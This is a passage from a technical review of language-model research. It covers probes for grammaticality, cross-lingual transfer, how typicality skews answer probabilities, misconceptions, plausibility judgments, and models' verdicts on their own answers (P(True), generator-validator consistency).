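Li and Kim next tested whether a probe fitted to one type of error also detects others. They used 40 BLiMP datasets that mark the word where the two sentences of a pair diverge, such as the verb in "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". They fitted a probe to each dataset and tested it on all 40, which gave 1,600 combinations per model. They used activations from the word just before the error, the word with the error and the end of the sentence.

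Before the error, the probes detected nothing beyond noise, as expected. All 25 models had some successful probes at the error and at the end of the sentence. The success rate at the end ranged from 7.8 percent for Pythia-14M to 94.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

Most of this success came from transfer between grammatical phenomena. Leaving out the combinations within one phenomenon lowered the success rate at the end of the sentence by 2.2 percent on average. A probe was still more accurate on the phenomenon it was fitted to, by about 7 points at the end of the sentence and 14 at the word with the error. Similarities between datasets in length, vocabulary and activations explained a small part of the accuracy, but the probes remained well above chance after a correction for these similarities.

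A probe fitted to one kind of error, such as pronoun errors, often carries some information about another, such as verb agreement errors. This would be hard to explain if each probe had only learned a surface pattern from one set of templates. Although this transfer is common, the probes' classifications are not reliable. In the five models with the strongest results, successful probes were right about 67 percent of the time in English.

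### From English to other languages

Wang and colleagues tested their English-trained probes on six other languages without further training. The table shows the AUC for the largest model, Gemma-2-9B.

| Language | String probability | English-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
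| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

A probe that had only memorized English word patterns would be unlikely to do this. The gains were mostly tiny in the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, with an increase of 0.01 in Dutch and Italian and none in Japanese.

Dutch minimal pairs were the exception. String probability chose the grammatical sentence more often than the probe did in all four models tested, with 86 against 84 percent for Gemma-2-9B and 84 against 77 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The same probes did better than probability when the Dutch sentences were pooled instead of compared in pairs. We would expect this if the probe's main advantage is that a sentence's message affects it less, because the message's effect on probability cancels out in a well-matched pair. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the probe was more accurate than probability on Chinese pairs in all four models.

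Probes trained on other languages transferred less well. For Llama-3.2-1B, their AUCs on the remaining languages were between 0.49 and 0.60. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' internal representations are centred on English, which dominates their training text. However, these probes were trained on collections of judged sentences instead of damaged text, which may also explain some of the gap.

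Some models have a direction for grammaticality that works across languages, but others mostly lack one. Li and Kim tested their five strongest models on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. Replacing probes trained on the test language with probes trained on English hardly lowered the success rate for the Llama models, but lowered it drastically for OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

### Training a probe against probability

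A model's activations also contain information about string probability. Wang and colleagues used the activations at the last token to predict between 51 and 68 percent of the variation in mean log probability. A probe's scores could therefore reflect probability rather than grammaticality. The modest correlations between probe scores and log probabilities make this less likely but don't rule it out.

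Li and Kim tested the possibility by reversing the usual relationship between probability and grammaticality in the training data:

1. Choose a dataset for testing and set it aside.
2. Sort the sentences in the other datasets by the probability the model gives them.
3. Take ungrammatical training sentences from the most probable 20 percent and grammatical ones from the least probable 20 percent.
4. Fit a mass-mean probe to these sentences.
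5. Test it on the dataset from the first step, where grammatical sentences are on average more probable, as usual.

If the original probe only followed probability, the new probe should point in the opposite direction, because its training data paired low probability with the label "grammatical". Accuracy would then fall, for example from 60 percent to 40 percent. If the probe follows grammaticality, accuracy should hardly change.

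The probe's accuracy hardly changed when Li and Kim reversed the usual relationship between grammaticality and probability. The largest drop among the 25 models was 3.19 percentage points, and one model's accuracy rose by 6.12 points. Li and Kim also strengthened the usual relationship, using probable grammatical sentences and improbable ungrammatical ones, and this changed accuracy by between −2.61 and +1.53 points. The reversed probe nearly always succeeded where the original had, except in the smallest models.

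These probe results are the best evidence so far against Katzir's claim that language models don't distinguish likelihood from grammaticality. At least in the larger models, the probes can't be detecting overall string probability.

The control does not rule out a narrower form of typicality, which is how expected a form is at one point in the sentence. Much of the difference in probability between the most and least probable sentences probably comes from their length, vocabulary and message. An ungrammatical sentence from the most probable fifth still contains an error, and that error is usually rarer than the correct form would be in the same place. A probe could therefore pass the test by detecting an unexpected form, without detecting that a rule was broken.

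Li and Kim's probes work on both agreement errors, which are common, and scrambled word order, which is rare. But a stricter test would use errors that most writers make.

### Overlap with plausibility and other properties

Li and Kim also checked whether their probes were detecting oddness in general. They used 26 datasets of English sentences that differ in ways other than grammaticality. Six of the datasets contrast events that range from probable to inconceivable. Nine contrast sentences by properties such as how easily a reader can picture them or how emotionally arousing they are, and eleven contrast true and false statements.

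Grammaticality probes succeeded on these datasets in 11.2 percent of cases, and probes for the other properties succeeded on grammaticality in 11.5 percent. Probes transferred between grammatical datasets in 55.9 percent of cases. The overlap was limited and concentrated in a few datasets.

Another test used the plausible and implausible parts of SCaMP. Every sentence in the implausible part is odd in meaning, so a probe for general oddness should have trouble telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones there. Li and Kim fitted probes to the plausible sentences and found that accuracy was on average only 1.06 points lower on the implausible ones. The largest average drop for any model was 4.34 points.

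They also tried to remove the overlap. Let φ be the difference vector for another property, calculated in the same way as θ. We can subtract the part of θ that points along φ:

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

In the example with two activations, the plausible sentences average (2, 2) and the implausible ones (−2, −2), so φ is (4, 4). The fraction is 8/32, or 0.25, and subtracting 0.25 × (4, 4) from (2, 0) leaves (1, −1). This new direction classifies all six sentences correctly and no longer responds to plausibility.

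In the real models, Li and Kim subtracted either the average direction of all 26 datasets or the dataset direction most similar to the grammaticality probe. The probes worked about as well as before, except in small models. When they instead subtracted the average direction of other grammaticality datasets, the probes stopped working. This confirms that the method can remove a signal and that different types of error share a signal.

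The subtraction removes only one direction, however. If a model represents plausibility along several directions, some of it could remain in the probe.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Successful probing shows that a model's activations differ between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but not that the difference affects what the model writes or which probabilities it assigns. *COMPASS* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, makes this distinction when choosing which parts of a model to adjust. Adjusting the parts whose activations differ most between correct and incorrect answers may have no effect on the output, or the opposite of the intended effect.

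*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) studies vectors that influence which of several sentence structures a model prefers. Changing the part of a vector that represented a verb's usual structure changed the model's preferences. The vectors also contained a signal for prediction errors, but the model didn't use it when producing text.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested for a link between probe accuracy and behaviour across 32 models. The probes recovered sentence structure, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. Their accuracy had no significant relationship with how often the models gave the grammatical sentence of a BLiMP pair the higher probability. On some of the hardest types of pair, whether the probe found the crucial link in a sentence matched whether the model got the pair right only 40 to 60 percent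 of the time. Because these probes detect structure rather than grammaticality, the result is more a warning about probing in general than a direct objection to Wang and colleagues or Li and Kim.

Researchers have to interfere with a signal to find out whether a model uses it. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, did this to individual activations, which they call units, in seven models. For each of BLiMP's 67 types of error, they used half of the sentence pairs to find the 1 percent of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then set these units to zero and compared string probabilities on the other half of the pairs.

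Switching off these units lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 points for a random 1 percent of units. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.91 in a Gemma model. Some models therefore seem to use these units when they assign probabilities, but the evidence is weak for others.

The important units also differed between types of error. Different kinds of agreement shared many of them, but no unit was in the top 1 percent for all 67 types. This is compatible with Li and Kim's general direction for grammaticality if that direction combines small contributions from many units. Wang and colleagues found that probes restricted to randomly selected activations still worked to some extent, which suggests that the information is widely distributed. However, probes using about ten well-chosen activations did much better than probes using ten random ones.

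A more direct test would shift a model's activations along the probe's direction and measure whether the model then gives ungrammatical continuations more or less probability. Neither probing study did this. Li and Kim leave the direction's causal role to future work, and they think the information in the activations may not always reach the output probabilities. That could explain why probes and probabilities succeed on different types of error.

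It is also unclear why training would produce such a direction, since nobody labels the training text for grammaticality. Li and Kim mention a proposal that true statements tend to appear together in text, as do false ones, so a model predicts better if it tracks which kind it is reading. Something similar could hold for grammar if a text with one error is likely to contain more. Another possible explanation is that the training text includes language lessons and linguistics papers that discuss which sentences are grammatical. Researchers could investigate both explanations in the Pythia and OLMo models, whose training text is public.

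## Whether the most probable answer is the true one

For facts, the counterpart of a string probability is P(a | q), the probability a model gives to an answer a after a question q. It is again the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

On a multiple-choice test, a researcher calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. The method works with base models and doesn't depend on how well a model follows instructions. But it assumes that the model treats the most probable text as true, and typicality can make that assumption false in several ways.

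An answer's probability depends partly on how common its wording is. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, and it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", a rarer name for the same country, "Canada" had the higher probability.

Words that often occur together also raise each other's probability. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, describe an earlier experiment with a text about visiting an art museum. The text ends with someone who got in "after waiting in a long", and the next word should be "line". Models gave "painting" a higher probability than "toothbrush", presumably because museums contain paintings, although neither word makes sense there.

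Popular misconceptions are a more serious problem, because what people commonly write is false and a model that predicts text well has to reproduce it. With negated statements, truth and probability can even be negatively correlated.

An answer's length also affects its probability, since every extra token lowers it. Researchers often use the mean log probability per token instead, but this doesn't always help. With the largest GPT-3 model, this change raised accuracy from 57.6 to 77.2 percent on HellaSwag, a test of how a passage continues, but lowered accuracy from 73.5 to 67.0 percent on the easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions.

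### Synonyms of the right answer

Common wording distorts results most when a test lists only one of several ways to express the right answer. Holtzman and colleagues call this *surface form competition*. A surface form is the exact string that expresses an idea, and all the strings that could follow a question compete for a total probability of 1.

In one example, a person wants to submerge himself in water and has to choose between "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible choice. But "Bathtub" is also a good answer and much more common, so it takes most of the probability even though it isn't on the list. "Puddle" can then receive a higher probability than "Whirlpool bath".

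Holtzman and colleagues propose correcting an answer's probability given the question by dividing it by the answer's probability without the question. Models estimate the probability of an isolated phrase poorly, so the researchers measure it after a short neutral text such as "the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid \text{neutral text})}$$

With invented probabilities, the correction works like this:

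| Answer | After the question | After the neutral text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool bath | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 200 |
| Puddle | 0.006 | 0.0003 | 20 |
| Cup | 0.004 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Coffee cup | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 2 |

"Puddle" has the highest probability after the question, but the question raises the probability of "Whirlpool bath" by a far larger factor. This factor is the score, and its logarithm is a pointwise mutual information, the quantity that SLOR averages over the words of a sentence.

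We can see what the correction removes by separating the idea c from the words a that express it. The probability of the words is the probability of the idea times the chance of wording it that way. If the question doesn't affect how people word the idea, the wording term is the same above and below the line and cancels:

$$\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)} = \frac{P(c \mid q)\,P(a \mid c)}{P(c)\,P(a \mid c)} = \frac{P(c \mid q)}{P(c)}$$

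The rarity of the phrase "whirlpool bath" no longer matters, but the score still depends on P(c), how common the idea is as an answer in general. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that this puts answers that fit many different questions at a disadvantage. Suppose "water" has a probability of 0.30 after a question and 0.05 without it, while "mercury" has 0.02 and 0.001. Dividing the first probability by the second gives scores of 6 and 20, so the correction picks "mercury" although the model gave "water" 15 times the probability after the question.

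The results are mixed in a way that fits this weakness. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model in percent.

| Test | Raw probability | Mean log probability | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| ARC, hard questions | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC, easy questions | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
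| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The correction was the best method, or tied for best, on 10 of 16 test sets for this model. It lowered the score by 10 points on the easy ARC questions, where Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the answers. If the right answers in a test are mostly common phrases, correcting for typicality removes useful information.

To check whether synonyms had caused the problem, the researchers reversed the questions in COPA, a test of cause and effect. The original version compares the probabilities of "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". The reversed version compares the probability of "the bar closed" after each cause. It scores the same string both times, so the answers no longer compete with their synonyms for probability. In one example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the answer's log probability from about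 −16 to −20 in the original version, but made almost no difference to the score in the reversed one.

Holtzman and colleagues conclude that surface form competition is the main reason raw probability does poorly, but their averages support this less clearly. Reversing the questions improved the accuracy of raw probability in four of eight models, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in three, including the two largest. The reversed questions are worded less naturally, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

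Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to calculate the most that synonyms could matter. Synonyms can only have the probability that the model doesn't give to the listed options. If "Whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of it went to synonyms of "Puddle", their combined total with "Puddle" would be 0.45, and "Whirlpool bath" would still be the most probable answer. In general, synonyms can't change the result when the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

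The easiest way to reduce the probability a model gives to answers outside the options is to show it the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three sets of questions, with a solved example in the prompt. When the prompt labelled the options with letters and the models answered with a letter, nearly all the probability went to those letters. For instruction-tuned models that saw the options and two solved examples, the probability given to synonyms could have changed at most 5 percent of the choices.

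But solving the synonym problem didn't reliably improve accuracy. Two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT-30B, did best when the prompt left out the options, even though they then put the least probability on the listed answers. The strongest models, text-davinci-003 and Flan-T5, did well only when the prompt included the options, and dividing by the answer's general probability usually made them less accurate. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend dividing for base models when the prompt leaves out the options, and advise against it for instruction-tuned models when the prompt includes them.

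### Wrong answers in many forms

Synonyms can make a model look worse than it is by dividing the probability of the right answer. Varied wrong answers can make it look better than it is, because each of them has little probability by itself. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, a single-author preprint on small models, Krestnikov (2026) measured how much this variety inflates scores on the usual test.

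Suppose half of the texts about a problem give the correct solution and the other half make one of ten equally common mistakes. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each mistake 0.05. The model passes every *pairwise test*, which compares the correct solution with one mistake, because the correct solution is ten times as probable. It passes even though the ten mistakes together are as probable as the correct solution.

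Minimal pairs for grammar have the same property. In Hu, Wilcox and colleagues' framework, each particular error has probability ε/K, where ε is the overall error rate and K is the number of equally likely errors. If writers made a mistake half of the time, but there were 20 possible mistakes, each faulty sentence would still be only one-twentieth as probable as the correct one.

Krestnikov avoids this by adding up all the false solutions:

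$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

In the example, the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5. A share of 50 percent means no preference, however many mistakes there are.

For the main experiment, Krestnikov trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, such as factoring and solving equations. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, with an average of 12 possible false solutions per problem. In the other, one false rule produced the errors in all problems of a given type, so each problem had only one possible false solution. The table gives the results in percent.

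| Model size (parameters) | Random errors, pairwise accuracy | Random errors, share | Consistent false rule, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

The largest of these models chose the correct solution in 87.4 percent of pairs, but correct solutions had only 59.0 percent of the total probability. Its preference for correct solutions was much weaker than the pairwise test suggests.

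Small models also spread probability over strings that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems without any false rule, the correct solution had a share of 99.7 percent in the largest model and only 64.1 percent in the smallest. A weak preference for correct solutions could therefore go unnoticed in the small models.

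Models of all sizes showed no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule. They preferred the true solution on slightly less than 50 percent of problems because the false solutions were a little shorter on average. When Krestnikov kept only the problems whose solutions had equal length, the share was between 46.7 and 49.3 percent. On new problems, larger models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters preferred the true solution about 50 percent of the time against a consistent rule and 54 to 57 percent of the time against random errors.

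Another experiment shows that the pairwise test can easily mislead. With one false rule per type of problem, the smallest model chose the correct solution in 47.0 percent of pairs. With two false rules, chosen at random for each problem, it did so in 79.1 percent, but the share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. The first version of the preprint treated this increase as evidence that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress, an argument Krestnikov has since withdrawn.

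A false rule can go undetected even if it is complex, as long as the model can learn it. In one test, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten offsets the false solution contained. The correct solution's share fell to about 43 percent in a model with 474 million parameters. The data can't show whether the model moved toward the false solutions or just became less certain of the correct one. Not every consistent rule goes undetected. When a rule changed only the first multiplication of a calculation, the correct solution's share was 55.6 percent in a model with 86 million parameters. Krestnikov doesn't know what makes this rule different.

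Varied errors make it harder to measure a preference, but they help anyone who wants the right answer. If 20 percent of texts are correct and the other 80 percent are split equally among 12 mistakes, each mistake has a probability of less than 7 percent, so the most probable answer is the correct one. In line with this, the 86-million-parameter model's most probable solutions to new problems were right 52.8 percent of the time after training with random errors and 35.5 percent after training with a consistent false rule.

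### Popular misconceptions

A misconception resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors, because many people make the same mistake in the same words. It can also be more common than the truth. When the false version made up 60 percent of Krestnikov's training text, models gave it the higher probability in 72 percent of pairs. That share rose to 90 percent when the false version made up 80 percent of the text.

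*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test of misconceptions. It has 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law, finance and politics, that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. Among the models tested, which included GPT-2 and GPT-3, the best was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models usually do better on other tests.

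We would expect this from a system that imitates text, because a larger model predicts human writing more accurately, including its mistakes. Lin and colleagues suggested that training models for something other than imitation would improve truthfulness more than making them larger. Developers now tune nearly all widely used assistants after initial training, so the 2021 result is better evidence about imitation than about current assistants.

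The test's questions were written to elicit popular falsehoods, so a score of 58 percent doesn't mean that 42 percent of a model's ordinary answers were false. A model could also score well by denying whatever many people believe, including truths such as that smoking causes cancer. A crossed design would detect this by including popular truths and obscure falsehoods. The questions have also been public since 2021, so a later model may have seen them and their answers during training.

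A model can also avoid false answers by giving none, so a truthfulness score is hard to interpret without a measure of how often the model gives useful answers. Krestnikov's experiments avoid the problems of public questions and evasive answers because the researcher controls the training text and scores fixed solutions. But they are less realistic, since a wrong rule for factoring doesn't closely resemble a health myth.

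### Frequency in place of inference

Typicality can affect a model's answer even when the question contains all the information needed to answer it. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) studies this by asking models whether one statement, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise.

The study describes two biases in how models judge whether one statement follows from another. One is *attestation bias*, which is relying too much on what the model remembers about the hypothesis, the statement that is supposed to follow. "Paris is the capital of France" doesn't follow from "Ada bought a bicycle", but a model with this bias might say that it does because it remembers that the hypothesis is true.

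*Relative frequency bias* is judging whether one statement implies another by how common their words are. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and statements with specific words often imply statements with general ones. If someone sprints, they run. A model can therefore often be right by answering "yes" whenever the premise has the rarer word. This shortcut fails when the premise has "strolled" and the hypothesis has "ran", because "strolled" is rarer but strolling isn't running.

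Both biases had large effects on behaviour in three major model families of the time. A test whose items mostly agree with these biases would therefore overestimate how well the models reason. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* labels each item by whether it agrees with a bias, so researchers can examine the conflicting items separately.

Puzzles with one right answer offer a cleaner test. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) traces the strengths and weaknesses of language models to their training in predicting the next word. One of its tasks is rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". Decoding follows the same steps whether or not the message is a likely sentence, so if models applied the rule perfectly, the probability of the message wouldn't affect their accuracy.

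It mattered how ordinary the right message was, as this invented example shows. Suppose a model has only partly worked out the code, and its evidence favours the right message over a wrong one by 10 to 1. If the wrong message is 100 times as probable as the right one when judged as ordinary text, and the model combines the two ratios, it will favour the wrong message by 10 to 1. When the right message is also the more ordinary one, the same weak evidence is more than enough for the model to choose it.

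*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated such tests with o1, an early OpenAI model trained specifically to reason. The four tasks were shift ciphers like rot-13, Pig Latin, swapping articles and reversing a sequence. o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tests, but it and the five older models were all more accurate when the right answer was a probable string.

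This suggests that training for reasoning reduces the effect of typicality without removing its cause. Current reasoning models are far more capable than o1, so the size of the effect in 2024 is a poor guide to its size now. A high overall score wouldn't show how large the effect is either, because it can hide a difference in accuracy between probable and improbable answers.

### Improbable and impossible events

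A report of an improbable event may be true, but a literal report of an impossible event must be false. Comparing the two therefore contrasts something unusual with something wrong, as does comparing a rare grammatical sentence with a common error.

In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five models on 1,215 sentence pairs. The models almost always gave "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than the impossible "The laptop bought the teacher". When both events were possible, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", the models were less consistent but still above chance at giving the likelier one a higher probability. The sentences in each pair contain the same words, so word frequency can't explain the successes. But the probabilities also depended on surface features, and they carried over less well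 when a sentence was reworded with synonyms than when it was made passive.

*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, 2024) found that log probabilities measure plausibility better than simple prompts do, in both base and instruction-tuned models. String probability is a poor test of grammar because plausibility influences it, but here plausibility is what the researcher wants to measure.

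There is still a gap in this evidence. In pairs like the one about the laptop, the possible event is also a typical one, so a model could succeed by recognizing typical events. Michaelov and colleagues separated the two with sentences that begin "The cure for the disease was discovered by the":

| Last word | Possible | Typical | Related to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
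| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

Base models were tested on 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin pairs for each comparison. Results from 35 models confirmed that typical events are easier to separate from impossible ones than from unusual but possible ones. Accuracy fell when the impossible word, such as "medication", was related to the context.

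The hardest comparison Michaelov and colleagues tested was between "guest" and "medication". Every model they tested performed at or below chance, giving the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half of the time. Smaller models often did better than larger ones. The researchers suggest that models may rely on typical events and related words instead of knowledge of the world.

Some of the sentences that seem impossible may describe possible events. In one pair, a car "was given a parking ticket" either "by the brake" or "by the explorer". "By the brake" could also mean "next to the brake", which is odd but possible. Such readings probably don't explain the whole result, but they make the labels less certain.

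String probability can also respond too weakly to plausibility. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) used Turkish sentences in which a clause could describe either of two nouns. When knowledge of the world supported one reading, people chose it 38.9 percentage points more often. The effect on three language models' probabilities was much weaker and less consistent, and in one model it was reversed.

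Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, got a more favourable result with a finer scale. They wrote 70 sets of event descriptions. One set describes baking a cake inside an oven (probable), an air fryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) and a sigh (inconceivable). An inconceivable event couldn't take place in any possible world, even one with different laws of nature.

Five GPT-2 and Llama-3 models, with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, all gave the four categories of events average probabilities in the expected order, from probable (highest) to inconceivable (lowest). Word frequency can't explain this order, because the final words of the inconceivable descriptions were more common in text than those of the other descriptions. A baseline that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text didn't separate the categories.

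The two studies can both be right. Michaelov and colleagues chose impossible words that fit the topic and possible words that don't. In *Shades of Zero*, the possible word often fits better. For example, detergent is an unusual but possible thing to wash your hair with, and it has more to do with washing than a rainbow does. An average difference between categories is also weak evidence about the most difficult pairs.

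Hu, Sosa and Ullman also asked people to rate how likely the events were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged 5.0 for impossible events and 4.2 for inconceivable ones, with no statistical difference between them. But the models' probabilities varied widely among these events. Sentences about equally unlikely events can therefore have very different probabilities, so string probability follows plausibility only roughly, especially near zero.

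The information may be clearer in the models' activations. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) took activations at the final full stop of paired sentences from two categories and averaged the differences, which gives the same kind of direction as a mass-mean probe for grammaticality. They computed the directions from sentences in *Shades of Zero* and tested them on three other datasets.

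In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions separated the categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. This was also true of the difficult pairs, including sentences from the same source as the English ones that Michaelov and colleagues used. Poor results with probabilities therefore don't prove that a model lacks the distinction. In smaller models the directions worked less well, and probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable events.

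Lepori and colleagues then used the activations to predict how many people would call an event possible. They fitted one statistical model to the positions of sentences along three of their directions and another to sentence probability. The table gives some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B in percent:

| Event | People who said "possible" | Predicted from activations | Predicted from probability |
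|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100 | 99 | 70 |
| Cleaning a road | 97 | 94 | 62 |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5 | 9 | 57 |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100 | 94 | 59 |
| Staying awake for five days | 53 | 67 | 63 |
| Staying awake for five years | 5 | 25 | 60 |

Probability hardly distinguishes a car from a cloud here, while the activations come close to people's answers. The comparison isn't quite even, because the activations give three numbers per sentence and probability gives only one. But three random directions, or the three that captured the most overall variation in the activations, also did worse than the three chosen directions.

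Improbable and impossible events were the hardest categories to tell apart. The direction that separates them appeared later in training and in larger models than the other directions did. It was also the hardest to interpret. It correlated with how likely people considered an event, but also with how easily they could picture it, whether the sentence describing it made sense, and how grammatical that sentence was.

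Lepori and colleagues have preliminary evidence that changing activations along these directions changes what a model writes, so the model may use them. But even a direction that perfectly separated possible events from impossible ones would leave most factual questions open, because a false claim can describe a possible event. For example, the claim that a baker in Lisbon discovered Neptune is false, even though a baker could have discovered it.

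## Asking a model whether an answer is right

A language model gives very different probabilities to a common and a rare wording of the same right answer, but "yes" is the correct reply when the model is asked whether either one is right. Its judgment of an answer could therefore depend less on how typical the answer is than the answer's probability does.

### Reading a probability of "true"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured such verdicts with *P(True)*, the probability a model gives to "true" when a prompt asks whether a proposed answer is true. The procedure has three steps:

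1. Give the model a question, such as "Who was the first president of the United States?", and sample an answer.
2. Put the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. Record the probability that the model gives to (A).

P(True) is most useful if it is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the answers are right. Among 100 answers with a P(True) of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are correct, the model is overconfident.

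A calibrated score can still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and gives every answer a P(True) of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5. Another model that gave 0.52 to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one would have an AUC of 1 despite being poorly calibrated.

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, mathematical word problems and programming. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

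Answers written by smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. A model tends to sample answers to which it assigns high probability, so its own mistakes are usually typical by its own measure, and that typicality can affect its verdict.

Showing the model several of its own answers before asking about one of them improved P(True) on all the tasks with short answers, but helped less with long answers such as computer programs. If the question is who the third US president was, for example, the prompt might list James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, then ask whether "James Monroe" is right.

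The models were better at comparing answers than at judging them one by one, as models often are with sentences. Replacing one option of a multiple-choice question with "none of the above" sharply reduced their accuracy. To choose that option, a model has to judge each of the others separately and reject them all, and even the largest model chose it too rarely.

In 2021, larger models had generally done worse on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. This pattern disappeared when Kadavath and colleagues had models choose from lettered options, and the largest models were also well calibrated on these questions. Having the true answer next to the misconception probably helps, so these results don't show that the models would reject the misconception on its own.

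These results date from 2022 and come mostly from base models. In a brief test, models tuned with human feedback were badly overconfident, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this. At that temperature, a 99 percent preference between two options falls to about 86 percent.

### Answers that a model gives and then rejects

In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but replied "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often a model's answers and verdicts agree. A model that approved everything would agree with itself perfectly, so for some tasks they asked the model for both right and wrong answers, then checked whether it approved only the right ones. For other tasks, they had it choose between two options in random order. Guessing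 gives about 50 percent agreement with either method.

GPT-4's verdicts agreed with its answers 75.8 percent of the time on average. Agreement was 95.3 percent on trivia but 62.0 percent on a puzzle about changing one number in a sum to reach a new total. Alpaca-30B, an open model, averaged 59.9 percent.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca-30B on the cases where its answers and verdicts agreed. Agreement rose to 93 percent, and both the answers and the verdicts became more accurate, although the training used no labels for right and wrong. But a model can generate a misconception and then judge it correct, so agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is true.

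*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter test that also covers answers a model is unlikely to give. It correlated two scores across many candidate answers. One was the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), that the model would continue the question with that answer, and the other was the log-odds that it would say "Yes" when asked whether the answer was right. Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters, was fairly unlikely to continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal", yet it agreed that poodles are mammals. Its most likely description of olives was "fruit", but it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

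On questions of this kind, the correlation was 0.76 over all candidates, but 0.55 among the correct ones and 0.45 among the incorrect ones. Much of the overall agreement therefore came from both scores being fairly accurate.

Forcing the two scores to agree can make a model worse. Training the verdicts to follow the answer probabilities raised the correlation to 0.94 but lowered the verdicts' AUC from 0.97 to 0.94. Training the answer probabilities to follow the verdicts raised the correlation to 0.87 and increased the share of candidates that the answer probabilities classified correctly from 84 to 90 percent. In this test, the verdicts contained information about correctness that the answer probabilities lacked.

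### Why a rare right answer can lose to a wrong one

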